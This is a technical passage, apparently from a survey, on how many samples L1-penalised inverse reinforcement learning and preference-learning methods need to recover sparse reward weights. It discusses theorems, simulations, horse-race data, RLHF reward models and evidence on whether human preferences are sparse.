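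An analyst who doesn't know β can still check a particular estimate. The third step of the proof needs only $\varepsilon\|\hat R\|_1\le1$, and the analyst can compute both the norm and the bound on ε. In the example with 1.4 billion samples, the bound on ε is 0.0016, so any estimate with an L1 norm of at most 625 satisfies this condition.

### Optimality without the right support

The theorem takes the expert's policy as known, so its samples aren't demonstrations. If an optimal expert always takes the same action in a given state, one visit to each state would reveal the policy. The number of demonstrations needed then depends on how long it takes to see every state, which the theorem doesn't bound.

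Success means only that the expert's policy is optimal under the learned reward. In the three-room example, the L1 solution is (0, 0, −1), while the person's reward is (1, 1, 0). The learned support contains the storeroom and neither of the offices. This problem is easy by the theorem's measure, since its margin is more than 300 times the 0.0032 of the previous example. A wide margin makes the learned reward a reliable explanation of the policy, but it is little evidence of which states the person cares about.

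Part of this error comes from the choice of an additive constant. Adding the same number to every state's reward leaves $\hat F_{ia}\cdot R$ unchanged, and the L1 norm is smallest when that number makes the median reward zero. At most half of the states can then have a positive reward, and at most half a negative one. If the true reward is zero in more than half of the states, its median is already zero and the choice of constant adds no error. In the three-room example, the person values two of the three rooms, so the true median is above zero and the constant does add error.

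The L1 penalty can drop features from even a very sparse reward, as in the earlier example where the expert always fetches coffee and the L1 solution leaves out mail. More transition samples would only make the analyst more confident in that solution.

The three-step proof would also work for linear rewards with other features, if $F_{ia}$ listed changes in expected feature counts instead of time spent in each state. Komanduru and Honorio mention basis functions only as future work, for continuous states. In a finite environment, the feature counts would all be computed from the same estimated transition probabilities. If every feature lies between −1 and 1, a bound on the total error in each original list $\hat F_{ia}$ also bounds the error for every feature, however many there are. The number of transition samples therefore needn't grow with the number of features, even logarithmically,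 although it would still grow with the number of states. This is possible because the setting doesn't require estimating the expert's feature counts from a sample.

### Tests on random problems

Komanduru and Honorio compared their programme with Ng and Russell's on randomly generated problems, 30 with 5 states and 5 actions and 30 with 7 of each. The discount factor was 0.1 and β was about 0.0032. They estimated the transition probabilities from trajectories simulated with random actions and gave both programmes the same estimates. A trial succeeded if the learned reward made the expert's policy optimal under the true probabilities.

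They report that their programme reached 100% success with slightly more samples than the theoretical sample size, while Ng and Russell's had a much lower success rate. The published version also tests multiplicative weights, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and a Gaussian process method, all of which also had much lower success rates.

The theoretical sample size probably leaves out the constants in the theorem, because with them included, near-certain success should have come before that size was reached, and it came after. For 7 states, p² log(pq)/β² is about 19 million, roughly 76 times smaller than the full bound. If the constants were left out, the experiments suggest that they are far too pessimistic.

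The comparison also favours the new programme because all of the random problems had the margin that its theorem assumes, and the test measured the property it was designed to guarantee. Multiplicative weights is designed to achieve a high return, and the Gaussian process method uses a different model of how experts choose. Because the tests didn't measure whether the learned support was correct, they are better evidence that the required margin of 1 protects against estimation error than that the L1 norm finds the right states.

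### How few samples could be enough?

*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) examines how many samples any method would need. It uses a family of problems with two actions. The expert's action always leads to every state with equal probability. The other action has slightly different probabilities, which vary from problem to problem. Each problem has a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal in that problem but in none of the others, so finding a reward that works amounts to identifying the problem.

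To build the family, they place points on a sphere with a minimum angle between any two, an arrangement called a spherical code. Neighbouring points form the corners of flat facets, and each facet defines one problem. The problem's reward vector points from the sphere's centre through the middle of the facet. Each difference between the two actions' probabilities is perpendicular to a plane through the sphere's centre and one side of the facet.

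In the smallest version there are as many problems as states, and if the points are oriented conveniently, each problem corresponds to one state. The other action is slightly more likely than the expert's to lead to that state, so a reward of −1 there makes the expert's action optimal. For 7 states and β = 0.0032, the probabilities are 14.8% for the other action and 14.3% for the expert's, so the analyst has to detect a difference of half a percentage point to find a reward that works.

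One observed transition provides very little information about such a small difference. Fano's inequality then gives a lower bound of order log p/(p²β²) on the number of samples. For 7 states and β = 0.0032, the formula implies that any method fails at least half the time with 372 samples or fewer. The earlier theorem guarantees a 95% chance of success only with 1.4 billion samples.

The paper's main bound, of order p log p, uses the same construction with a margin that shrinks as the number of states grows. For 1,000 states, it is about 810 samples. Since β falls roughly as $p^{-3/2}$ in this family, the earlier upper bound grows at least as fast as p⁶ log p, so the two bounds differ greatly even in their growth rates.

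The general proof has a faulty step, which puts a lower limit on the cosine of an angle. In the smallest version this limit is always greater than 1, which is impossible. Both bounds above use the smallest version, but the margin they need can be checked directly. With the convenient orientation, the reward of −1 on the special state has a margin of at least β whenever there are four or more states.

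In simulations with 7 states, 7 actions and β of about 0.0032, Komanduru and Honorio found that all five methods from the earlier comparison succeeded less than half the time near the lower bound and improved only well above it. These results are consistent with the bound but don't show that it is close to the true requirement, since a much higher bound could also be correct. The random test problems differ from the specially constructed ones, so they don't test the theorem directly.

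### Results with other kinds of data and sparsity

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) extends this approach to continuous states by representing the transitions with orthonormal basis functions. Success still means that the expert's policy is optimal under the learned reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 paper on constrained problems is closer to learning from demonstrations, because it counts expert trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that the environment is known and that the true weights have an L1 norm of at most 1, and they impose the same limit on the estimate. If every feature lies between −1 and 1, then

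$$n\ge\frac{32}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2p}{\delta}$$

sufficiently long trajectories are enough for the learned policy to come within ε of the expert's regularised return under the true reward. Here ε is a tolerance for the average return per step, with discounting. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 136,000 trajectories for 1,000 features and 224,000 for a million.

With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the same trajectories also guarantee that the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities add up to at most 0.32, on average over the states the expert visits. Like the other logarithmic bounds on imitation, this bound doesn't require identifiable weights and doesn't guarantee the right support.

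Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's simulation comes closer to testing sparse recovery. The environment is a grid of 36 cells with one feature per cell, and the true reward is 0.5 in two cells and zero elsewhere. They learned rewards from datasets of 10 to 10,000 trajectories, with ten runs for each size, and limited either the L1 norm or the Euclidean norm of the weights. The rewards learned with the L1 limit were much closer to the true one. This held even when the learner ignored the safety constraints that the expert had followed, although the learned policy was then quite inaccurate. They attribute the advantage to sparsity.

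This is encouraging, since behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward when every cell has its own feature. But the limits on the two norms were 1 and $1/\sqrt2$, exactly the norms of the true weights. An analyst normally wouldn't know these norms when choosing a limit, and a looser limit might allow nonzero weights on extra features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also measure distance from the true reward, ignoring constants, so the result doesn't show how often the learned reward was nonzero in exactly the right two cells.

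In another experiment, they used the expert's exact behaviour and compared learning with all 36 features to learning with only the 20 for cells on the edge of the grid, which were enough to represent the true reward. With the 20 features, they recovered the reward almost perfectly. When they removed the safety constraints, the learned policy's state–action frequencies differed from the expert's by about 10⁻⁷ in total, compared with 0.02 for all 36 features. Knowing in advance that 16 weights were zero was enough to identify the reward without any penalty.

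Shehab and colleagues call a reward sparse if it changes only a few times during a task. L1-type penalties are a common substitute for counting changes, but the backward search described earlier minimises the count exactly. The search can safely make each period of constant reward as long as possible, because whether a constant reward can explain a period doesn't depend on the reward chosen for later periods. This follows from potential shaping, since adding the same shaping term at every step of a period keeps the reward constant within it while adjusting for any values that come later. The search finds the times at which the reward must have changed, but not which features matter. Shehab and colleagues also extend the method to policies estimated from finite data, with probabilistic guarantees.

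Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 paper has the strongest guarantee for weights learned from trajectories. They mention sparsity as a kind of structure that reward models can encode, but their theorem doesn't assume it. For a soft-optimal expert and deterministic transitions, the p/n rate given earlier for the divergence also holds for the squared weight error, measured by H. With random transitions, p is replaced by an effective dimension, which may be larger. This dimension compares how much the feature totals vary between trajectories with how much the behaviour reveals about the weights.

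The theorem applies only above a minimum number of trajectories, which can be very large. In the earlier example of shifts with 1,000 separate decisions, this minimum is about 15 million shifts for δ = 0.05, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The L1 penalty needs only about 400 shifts to find the right support and signs. The difference arises partly because the bounds are loose and partly because the 2026 theorem also has to cover weights that aren't sparse.

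### The missing theorem

The table compares what counts as data and as success in each result. The rates omit constants and the dependence on the discount factor, and the rate for the 2019 result also assumes a fixed α.

| Result | What it counts | Main assumption | What success means | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, 2000 | nothing | optimal expert, known policy | expert's policy is optimal | no finite-sample guarantee |
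| Komanduru and Honorio, 2019 | sampled transitions | known policy, margin β | expert's policy is optimal | d² log(pq)/β² is enough |
| Komanduru and Honorio, 2021 | sampled transitions | known policy, margin β | expert's policy is optimal, without ties | log p/(p²β²) is necessary |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023 | expert trajectories | known environment, L1 norm at most 1 | nearly the expert's return | log p/ε² is enough |
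| Shehab and colleagues, 2025 | nothing in the exact version | known policy and environment | fewest reward changes over time | exact, in polynomial time |
| Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026 | expert trajectories | known environment, invertible H | small weight error and similar behaviour | error of order p/n |

No one appears to have published a proof that L1-penalised inverse reinforcement learning recovers the support and signs of the reward weights from multi-step demonstrations. No result in the table accounts for both the transitions needed to learn the environment and the demonstrations needed to learn the expert's policy. Shehab and colleagues note that other recent work tries to learn the whole set of rewards that explain the behaviour. This avoids choosing a wrong reward but does not determine which features belong in the support.

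Exact recovery without the L1 penalty does follow from the 2026 theorem with a little extra work. Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of H. If the squared error measured by H is at most e, no single weight can be off by more than $\sqrt{e/\mu}$. Suppose the analyst knows a lower bound b on the size of every nonzero true weight. Deleting all estimated weights smaller than b/2 then gives the right support and signs, as long as every error is below b/2. For a soft-optimal expert in a known deterministic environment, this takes a number of trajectories of order

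$$\frac{p\,\log(1/\delta)}{\mu\,b^2},$$

provided that this is above the theorem's minimum. The argument covers multi-step tasks and doesn't need the incoherence condition. But it requires H to be invertible for all p features, and the number of demonstrations grows at least in proportion to p.

No published proof establishes exact recovery with a number of demonstrations that grows only as log p. For a soft-optimal expert in a known environment, the main results needed for such a proof already exist, and the earlier witness argument combines them into a bound of order K²k² log p.

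A theorem specific to inverse reinforcement learning would be more useful if it replaced the incoherence condition with one that an analyst could check from the environment. It would also need to handle estimated transition probabilities, which add errors to H and the predicted feature counts. The 2019 proof controls this kind of error for an optimal expert, but its margin condition has no direct counterpart for an expert who chooses each available action with positive probability.

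## What do exact recovery theorems for choices and rankings add?

Exact recovery theorems with an L1 penalty do exist for the simplest kind of demonstration, a single choice. A soft-optimal expert with only one decision to make has no later value to consider, and chooses option a from a menu with probability

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(a))}{\sum_b\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(b))}.$$

This is the multinomial logit model from economics. With two options on the menu it becomes the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, and the Plackett–Luce model extends it to rankings. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that a ranking in this model is a series of choices, in which the person picks a favourite from the menu, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. For the one-decision robot with true weights (2, 1, 0) on coffee, mail and corridor,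 the ranking "coffee, mail, dock" has probability 0.665 × 0.731, or about 49%.

A ranking is more informative than a choice because it also compares the options the person passed over. If the analyst already knows that the corridor has zero weight, one ranking of the robot's three options is about as informative as two choices for estimating the coffee weight and about as informative as three for the mail weight. But rankings don't shrink the kernel, because they, like choices, depend only on reward differences between options on the menu, and the weights (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) give the same differences.

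Letting the analyst choose which options the person compares does help. To find out whether the person cares about the corridor, the analyst can ask them to compare a robot crossing it empty with one staying at the dock, even if no robot in the building would ever make that crossing.

### A support theorem for rankings

In Liu and colleagues' model, an option's score combines a sparse weighted sum of features, as in a linear reward, with an unpenalized utility for the item itself, which can take any value. Suppose the robot's operator repeatedly ranks the lifts in the building. The features might include the current queue and the floor the lift is on, while the utility captures any preference for a particular lift that the features don't explain.

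The utilities can absorb the effect of any feature that never changes. If lift 3 is always the red one, a liking for red looks the same as a liking for lift 3. The L1 estimate then gives colour a weight of zero, even if the operator cares about it, because the utilities explain the rankings equally well and are not penalised.

To account for this, the identifiability theorem requires the rankings to link all the items, directly or through other items. It also requires every set of 2k features to be linearly independent after the analyst subtracts the part of each feature that the utilities can explain. The second requirement is the earlier condition on kernel vectors with 2k nonzero entries, applied after the subtraction. It covers all the candidate features, so it fails if even one never changes.

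For finite data, let J be the number of items and n the number of rankings. The main assumptions are that

- the number of items in each ranking, the utilities, the features and the L1 norm of the true weights all stay bounded,
- the relevant features neither nearly duplicate each other nor mimic the utilities,
- the incoherence condition holds after subtracting what the utilities can explain,
- enough rankings link every group of items to the rest.

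The last assumption involves a kind of diameter, D, which limits how far errors in the utilities can build up from one item to the next. Liu and colleagues set the penalty to

$$\lambda=c\,\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{\log(J+p)}{n}},\;\frac{JD}{n}\right\}$$

and require n to be much larger than $D^2\big(Jk+k^2\log(J+p)\big)$. With a probability that approaches 1 as J grows, the estimate is then unique, contains no irrelevant feature, and has a Euclidean error in the feature weights of order $\sqrt k\,\lambda$. The proof is a version of the primal-dual witness argument. If every nonzero true weight also exceeds a large enough multiple of $\sqrt k\,\lambda$, the estimated support is exactly right. The theorem mentions only the support, but the signs follow too, because an error smaller than a weight can't change its sign.

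So if J, k and the smallest weight stay fixed, the required number of rankings grows only with log p. A theorem of this kind is missing for multi-step demonstrations.

The theorem requires n to be at least of order k³ log(J + p), a steeper dependence on k than it first appears. This follows from the minimum-weight condition, because the L1 norm of the true weights is bounded and so the smallest of the k nonzero weights is at most a constant divided by k. The theorem also assumes complete rankings, so it covers choices between two options but not choices from three or more, which reveal only the top option. The same proof would probably work for first choices, whose probability is the first factor of the ranking's probability, but that would be a separate result.

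Liu and colleagues also show that random data can satisfy these assumptions. The main requirements are that the relevant features are well behaved and that the irrelevant features have mean zero and are independent of the relevant ones. An analyst who writes the menus can arrange this by randomising the features, but an analyst who works from demonstrations cannot.

### Simulated comparisons and real horse races

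The simulations used paired comparisons with 1,000 features, of which 30 or 50 had equal nonzero weights. The estimate almost never included an irrelevant feature, so nearly all failures came from omitting relevant features. As the weights grew, the success rate rose sharply from zero to one. With more items, this rise occurred at smaller weights, probably because the number of comparisons also increased, from about 4,900 for 100 items to 60,000 for 500.

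These conditions are fairly easy. The features were independent of each other, so the simulations didn't test incoherence. The simulations also always had more comparisons than unknown parameters, whereas the theory allows for fewer.

The penalty was also smaller than the theorem suggests, because Liu and colleagues used only the first term in the formula for λ. With 300 items, the second term would be about four times as large as the first if D is about log 300, which is the order of D in their random designs. Since the smaller penalty kept out irrelevant features, the second term may be needed only for the proof.

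Their real data come from 1,114 horse races in Hong Kong, with 1,796 horses and 2,879 candidate features, such as the weight carried and the jockey's record. They fitted three models to the first 885 races and predicted the other 229. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of races:

| Model | Features kept | Winner correct | First two in order | First three in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
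| Horse utilities only | 0 | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Utilities and L1 penalty | 103 | 44 | 13 | 4 |
| Utilities and all features, no penalty | 2,852 | 37 | 2 | 0 |

The L1 model predicted six more winners than the utilities alone, which could easily be luck. The evidence against using every feature without a penalty is stronger, because that model's average log loss on the test races was 49.2, compared with 24.8 for the L1 model.

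Nobody knows the true support here, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the 103 selected features match it, because it requires many more races than horses and the data had fewer races than horses. Liu and colleagues also chose λ by cross-validation, which measures how well the model predicts, and a few small unnecessary weights barely change that.

A different problem arises with the feature that has the largest weight, the horse's average finishing position in past races, where a higher number means worse results. Its weight was −0.32 in a model without horse utilities, as one would expect, but +0.65 in the full model. Liu and colleagues explain that the utilities capture much of the horse's ability, so in the full model the feature measures how the horse's record compares with its estimated ability. The positive weight seems to help prediction, since setting it to zero reduced the number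 of correctly predicted winners from 44 to 38. Both signs could be right for their own model, so the correct sign depends on what else the analyst includes in the reward. This matters if someone wants to read the signs as a person's likes and dislikes.

### Small errors don't guarantee the right support

The theorems by Yao and colleagues cover paired comparisons without item utilities. The rates below are for the squared error in predicted reward differences. The last column gives the rates for 10,000 comparisons and 1,000 features, 5 of which are relevant, leaving out all constants.

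| Method | Rate | Condition on the pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, no sparsity | p/n | none | 0.1 |
| L1 penalty, slow rate | √(k log p / n) | none | 0.059 |
| L1 penalty, fast rate | k log p / n | restricted eigenvalue | 0.0035 |
| Search over all supports of size k | k log(p/k)/n | any 2k features independent | 0.0026 |

The last rate is the best achievable rate given earlier, provided that the pairs vary in all p directions. The slow rate follows from the same argument as the earlier bound $2\lambda\|\theta^*\|_1$, since k weights with a bounded Euclidean norm have an L1 norm of order at most √k.

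The fast rate needs the restricted eigenvalue condition. Let Σ be the average of $xx^\top$ over the pairs, where x is the difference between the two options' features. For every set S of at most k features, the condition requires

$$v^\top\Sigma v\ge\tfrac12\|v\|_2^2\quad\text{whenever}\quad \sum_{j\notin S}|v_j|\le3\sum_{j\in S}|v_j|.$$

If λ is at least twice the largest noise term, the error of the L1 estimate always has most of its weight on the true support. The pairs therefore only need to be informative about errors in such directions, so Σ can be singular.

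None of these theorems guarantees that the estimate has the correct support. In the earlier menu with two errands, two docks and one empty crossing, H is invertible, so a condition like this one holds with some constant, possibly below ½, but the L1 estimate still includes the corridor, however small λ is. Excluding the corridor requires incoherence, because the restricted eigenvalue condition only prevents large errors.

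If every nonzero weight has magnitude at least a known b, deleting all estimated weights with magnitude below b/2 recovers the correct support and signs here too. This takes on the order of k log p / b² comparisons and doesn't require incoherence, because the fast-rate theorem also bounds the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true weights.

However, the constants in the fast-rate theorem can become very large when there are many features. Yao and colleagues treat L, the largest Euclidean distance between two options, as fixed. But the restricted eigenvalue condition requires each feature's average squared difference to be at least ½. With p features, the average squared distance between options is therefore at least p/2, so L is at least √(p/2). The error bound grows roughly exponentially with L. For 1,000 features and weights with a norm of up to 1, its constant is above 10²².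 The rate itself is probably fine, because Liu and colleagues cite the equivalent rate as standard for L1-penalised multinomial logistic regression. A proof that bounded each feature separately might avoid the large constants.

### A growing share of selected weights

Yao and colleagues also tested the L1 penalty on the reward models used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then train a language model to score well on it. The reward model is also a language model, but its last layer outputs a single number, and the L1 penalty applies only to that layer's weights.

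One set of experiments trained all the layers. On rm-static, a dataset of about 76,000 compared pairs of responses, the penalty improved test accuracy by 0.9% for both Pythia-70M and Llama-3.2-1B, two small open models. This estimate comes from a curve fitted across many penalties. In a separate comparison with three models and two datasets, the gains were 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points, but those are for the best of 13 penalties, which favours the penalised models. The theory doesn't really apply to these experiments, because the features change during training. The network can double a feature and halve its weight, which lowers the penalty without changing the reward.

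The other experiments fit the theory better. They froze every layer of Llama-3.2-1B except the last, so the reward was linear in 2,048 fixed features, and they set λ to 0.5/√n without tuning. Accuracy was at least 3% higher than with no penalty, but the gain could come from shrinking the weights in general. Testing an L2 penalty as well would have helped to tell whether sparsity was responsible.

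On rm-static, the L1 estimate kept about 4.5% of the weights (roughly 92) with 800 comparisons and 7.5% (roughly 154) with 3,200. On the other dataset, SHP, the share rose from 4.2% to 7.2%. A large enough L1 penalty produces a sparse estimate whatever the true reward is, so these small shares don't establish that people's preferences depend on only a few percent of the features. The penalty halved from 0.018 to 0.009 between the two sample sizes, which allowed more nonzero weights.

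A completely dense reward could produce the same numbers. Suppose the features are independent, sampling noise is negligible, and the j-th largest weight is proportional to $j^{-1.36}$. All 2,048 weights are then nonzero, but the L1 estimate keeps only those above a cut-off proportional to λ. Halving λ multiplies the number kept by 1.67, the same increase as on rm-static.

If the reward were exactly sparse, the share of weights kept should eventually level off. False positives wouldn't make it grow much, because the noise shrinks at the same rate as the penalty. Two sample sizes are too few to tell, since with 200 relevant features the number of weights kept might also go from 92 to 154 on its way to 200. The full dataset of 76,000 comparisons would be a better test. The estimate should keep about 24% of the weights if the reward is like the dense example, while the share should level off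 near 10% if the reward has 200 relevant features.

### Sparse rewards can have dense policies

Developers can also skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the language model's own probabilities to people's choices, treating the change in a response's log-probability as its reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines whether DPO loses the benefit of a sparse reward. It doesn't in a one-step linear problem, because the reward and the policy have the same weights. But with two or more steps, the policy also has to reflect what each choice makes possible later.

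Suppose the robot first chooses one of 300 rooms, each containing some number of cups of coffee, and then either delivers all the cups in that room or leaves with none. The person's reward has one nonzero weight, which is 2 for each cup delivered. A room's soft value is 0.69 if it is empty, 2.13 with one cup and 4.02 with two. A policy model for the first choice, with one feature per room, has to learn each room's value separately, and most of its weights will be nonzero if the number of cups varies a lot between rooms.

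Shi and colleagues prove a gap in error between explicit reward modeling and direct fitting for responses of two tokens, the units of text that a language model produces one at a time. The reward for the first token is sparse, but the value of what follows depends on many of that token's features. An explicit reward model fitted by searching over all sparse supports has squared error of order k log p / n, whereas direct fitting has error of at least order p/n.

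Only the exhaustive search has a proved advantage over direct fitting. The lower bound for direct fitting applies only when n is at least of order p² log p. With 1,000 features, 5 relevant features and 10 million comparisons, the guaranteed error of the L1 method is about 0.0019, leaving out constants, which is larger than the 0.0001 for direct fitting. The L1 method may well share the advantage, since its fast rate is almost as good as that of the exhaustive search.

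The construction also helps the reward model by including the dense part of the value in the features of the second token, so the reward model doesn't have to learn it. Someone fitting the policy directly could compute that part from the features and the original language model, subtract it, and look for a sparse remainder. The lower bound assumes that they don't. This seems to be how DPO works in practice, but the sparsity is still present and could be recovered. Inverse reinforcement learning routinely does this kind of calculation, since it uses the environment to compute future value from the reward.

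In experiments with GPT-2-large, an older language model, and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models outperformed the rewards implied by DPO when data were scarce. This agrees with the theory, but the experiments didn't measure sparsity. The paper's evidence that real rewards are sparse includes the 4.2% to 7.5% figures from Yao and colleagues. Shi and colleagues show that direct fitting can do better when the reward model can't represent the true reward. For a linear reward, this could happen if the candidate features left out something the person cares about.

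### From one choice to many steps

If the trips in a shift don't affect each other, a shift of ten trips is ten choices, and theorems about choices apply with ten times the sample size. The problem is harder when one choice changes which options are available later.

With deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state, the analyst can still treat the whole shift as one choice from a menu of all possible trajectories. Ten steps with three actions each give 59,049 trajectories. But the theorem by Liu and colleagues is little use here because every shift has the same menu. No trajectory's features ever change, so the item utilities would absorb the entire reward. The analyst has to leave those utilities out, which gives the penalised loss for demonstrations again. Features also accumulate over the shift, so the corridor total rises along with the errand totals.

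With random transitions, the person chooses actions but not outcomes, so even this version of the single choice no longer works. The choice at each step depends on expected future value, which generally isn't linear in the weights. The example with the 300 rooms shows this nonlinearity even without randomness. With a weight of 2 per cup, a room with one cup is worth 1.43 more than an empty room. Doubling the weight to 4 raises the difference to 3.33, which is more than twice as much. In a single choice, the difference would exactly double.

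With demonstrations, the analyst also needs to know the dynamics. A comparison gives the features of both options, but a demonstration shows only what the person did, so the analyst has to work out where the other actions would have led. Mistakes about this don't average out over more demonstrations. Suppose a faulty model of the building puts the predicted corridor count off by 0.02 per trip. With λ = 0.05 per trip, the penalty can keep this error from adding the corridor to the support. With 25 times as many demonstrations, the analyst would normally reduce λ to 0.01, and the same error could then add it.

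## Are rewards that express human intentions sparse in the features available?

The theorems in which the required number of demonstrations grows as log p assume that the true reward puts weight on only a few of the p listed features, or at least has a small L1 norm. Whether this holds depends on what the person wants and on how the analyst wrote the feature list.

### Sparse in which features?

Suppose the person cares only about coffee, with weight 2, but the log instead records the total number of items delivered and the number of coffees minus the number of letters. The coffee count is half the sum of these two features, so the same reward now has two nonzero weights, each equal to 1, instead of one. For a person who values coffee and letters equally, the same change of features reduces two nonzero weights to one.

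Apart from a change of scale, this is a 45-degree rotation of the two features. A random rotation of 1,000 features spreads a single weight of 1 over all of them, each typically about 0.03 in size. The L1 norm rises from 1 to about $\sqrt{2p/\pi}$, or 25. The earlier bound on imitation is proportional to this norm and shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, so keeping the bound fixed takes about 640 times as many demonstrations if the sampling errors stay about the same size. That factor is $2p/\pi$, so the required number of demonstrations grows faster than $p$, which removes the benefit of the logarithm.

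Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proves a related result for classification. A method is rotationally invariant if rotating all the inputs leaves its predictions unchanged. L2-penalised logistic regression is one example. In the worst case, any such method needs a number of examples that grows at least linearly with the number of features, p, even when a single feature determines the label. L1-penalised logistic regression isn't rotationally invariant, and the number of examples it needs to predict nearly as well as the best sparse weights grows with log p. In simulations with one relevant feature and 100 examples, the L1 version's error stayed very low with up to 1,000 features, while the L2 version's error quickly approached 50% as features were added.

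The L1 method performs better because the relevant direction happens to be one of the axes. Ng lists any method that first replaces the features with their principal components as rotationally invariant, so compressing the robot's log this way before applying an L1 penalty would lose that advantage.

For language models, the right choice of features isn't obvious. Yao and colleagues' penalty kept small shares of the weights, but those weights apply to coordinates of a network's last layer, and nobody chose those coordinates to match people's concerns.

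### Evidence that few features matter

*Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) argues that people have limited attention, so they usually consider fewer attributes than could affect a choice. Choice researchers call it attribute non-attendance when someone ignores an attribute completely. In a linear reward, that attribute would have a weight of exactly zero, as the theorems require.

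Estimates of how many people ignore an attribute depend on the statistical model. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) uses a flexible model that can distinguish ignoring an attribute from caring about it slightly. Waiting time was the only attribute that people seemed to ignore. About 23% did so, though this may be partly because the model doesn't allow anyone to like waiting. Earlier studies reported much higher rates, many of which were artefacts of more restrictive models. In a recent experiment on public transport fares, *Does fare communication format matter?* (2026), 11.3% of respondents chose the same option in all eight tasks, which is weak evidence that they ignored attributes.

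These studies also start from short lists of attributes. According to *A step-by-step guide to design, implement, and analyze a discrete choice experiment* (2020), 70% of such experiments use three to seven attributes, which researchers select from a longer list beforehand. Such an experiment can show that someone ignores one attribute out of five, but not that they care about only two out of 300. The experiment also directs respondents' attention. If it describes political candidates only by age and gender, respondents will probably think only about those two attributes.

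Simple decision rules are another reason to expect sparsity. Someone using a "fast and frugal" rule might compare two options on the most important attribute and look at the next only if the options tie. For three yes-or-no attributes, a linear reward with weights 4, 2 and 1 leads to the same choices, because each weight exceeds the sum of the later ones. Every attribute can therefore have a nonzero weight even if one attribute decides most choices. Ng simulated weights that halve from each feature to the next, and L1 again predicted much better than L2 when there were many features. Exact recovery would be much harder here, since the tenth weight is only 1/512 of the first.

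The best evidence for sparsity in AI training data comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal representation of a text as a combination of a few features from a longer list. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained one on each of seven datasets of human choices between chatbot responses. The input was the difference between the two responses' embeddings (numerical summaries of the text). Each autoencoder had 32 features, about four of which were active for a typical pair. A language model then described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis".

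A logistic regression on these 32 features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fine-tuned reward model reached 0.766, so the regression achieved about two-thirds of its improvement over chance. It also achieved 84% of the improvement available from the full embeddings, which suggests that most of the remaining gap comes from information the embeddings lack and not from the small number of features. Larger autoencoders barely improved the predictions. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of this work, reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the signal in each of six datasets.

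The features also match people's stated reasons to some extent. In one dataset, a language model judged that at least one of the four active features matched the written explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

This is fairly good evidence that a short list can predict choices well. It's weaker evidence that the remaining weights are zero. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, where the relevant features may be different. And a sparse autoencoder makes the features of each response sparse, which is different from making the reward weights sparse. If x is the representation and the autoencoder approximates it as $\sum_m z_m f_m$, a reward that is linear in x becomes

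$$w\cdot x\;\approx\;\sum_m z_m\,(w\cdot f_m).$$

Only a few of the $z_m$ are nonzero for any one response, but the weights $w\cdot f_m$ will generally all be nonzero. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model whose scores trace back to a small number of features. Every response's score could depend on only a few features even if the weight vector were dense.

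*SparseRM* (2025) selects the features that best separate preferred from rejected responses. For a test of truthfulness, four of the top ten were directly about whether statements are correct, including one for "WRONG, untrue remarks". Others were less obviously relevant, such as one for joking and pranks. The method selects a short list of fixed length, so the length isn't evidence of how many features people care about.

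### Small concerns, context and thresholds

A person's intentions might instead consist of a few large concerns and very many small ones. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a shift with 1,000 separate decisions, two features have a weight of 0.5 and another hundred have a weight of 0.05. Finding the two large weights takes about 400 shifts, but finding the hundred small ones takes about 34,000. With 400 shifts, the L1 estimate would almost certainly contain only the two large weights. It would look like the reward of a person with two concerns, even though the small weights add up to 5 and the large ones to 1.

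One response is to recover only the large weights. *Some sharp performance bounds for least squares regression with L1 regularization* (2009) treats every weight below a chosen cut-off as irrelevant for practical purposes. This is reasonable if the small weights are also unimportant in combination, but a hundred of them can outweigh a large one if they all push the reward in the same direction.

Weights can also depend on context. On LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowers a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, Movva and colleagues find that engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lowers the chance of winning by 14 points. Jokes raise that chance on Reddit and LMArena and lower it in HH-RLHF. Differences between the people involved may explain some of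 this, but the effect on a pooled estimate is the same. If a feature has weight +1 in half the data and −1 in the other half, and is equally informative in both, its pooled weight is zero and the penalty removes it, even though it matters in both halves.

Community Alignment gives a clearer example, within one dataset, of a preference that depends on context. Responses that emphasise sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that the annotators disliked mentions of sustainability that were irrelevant to the question. The linear model has no feature for relevance to the question, so it puts a large negative weight on sustainability itself.

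An analyst could add the product of every pair of existing features as a new feature. With 300 original features, this raises log p from 5.7 to 10.7, so the number of samples needed grows by less than a factor of two. Correlation is a harder problem, because a product of two features is often highly correlated with both, which can violate the incoherence condition.

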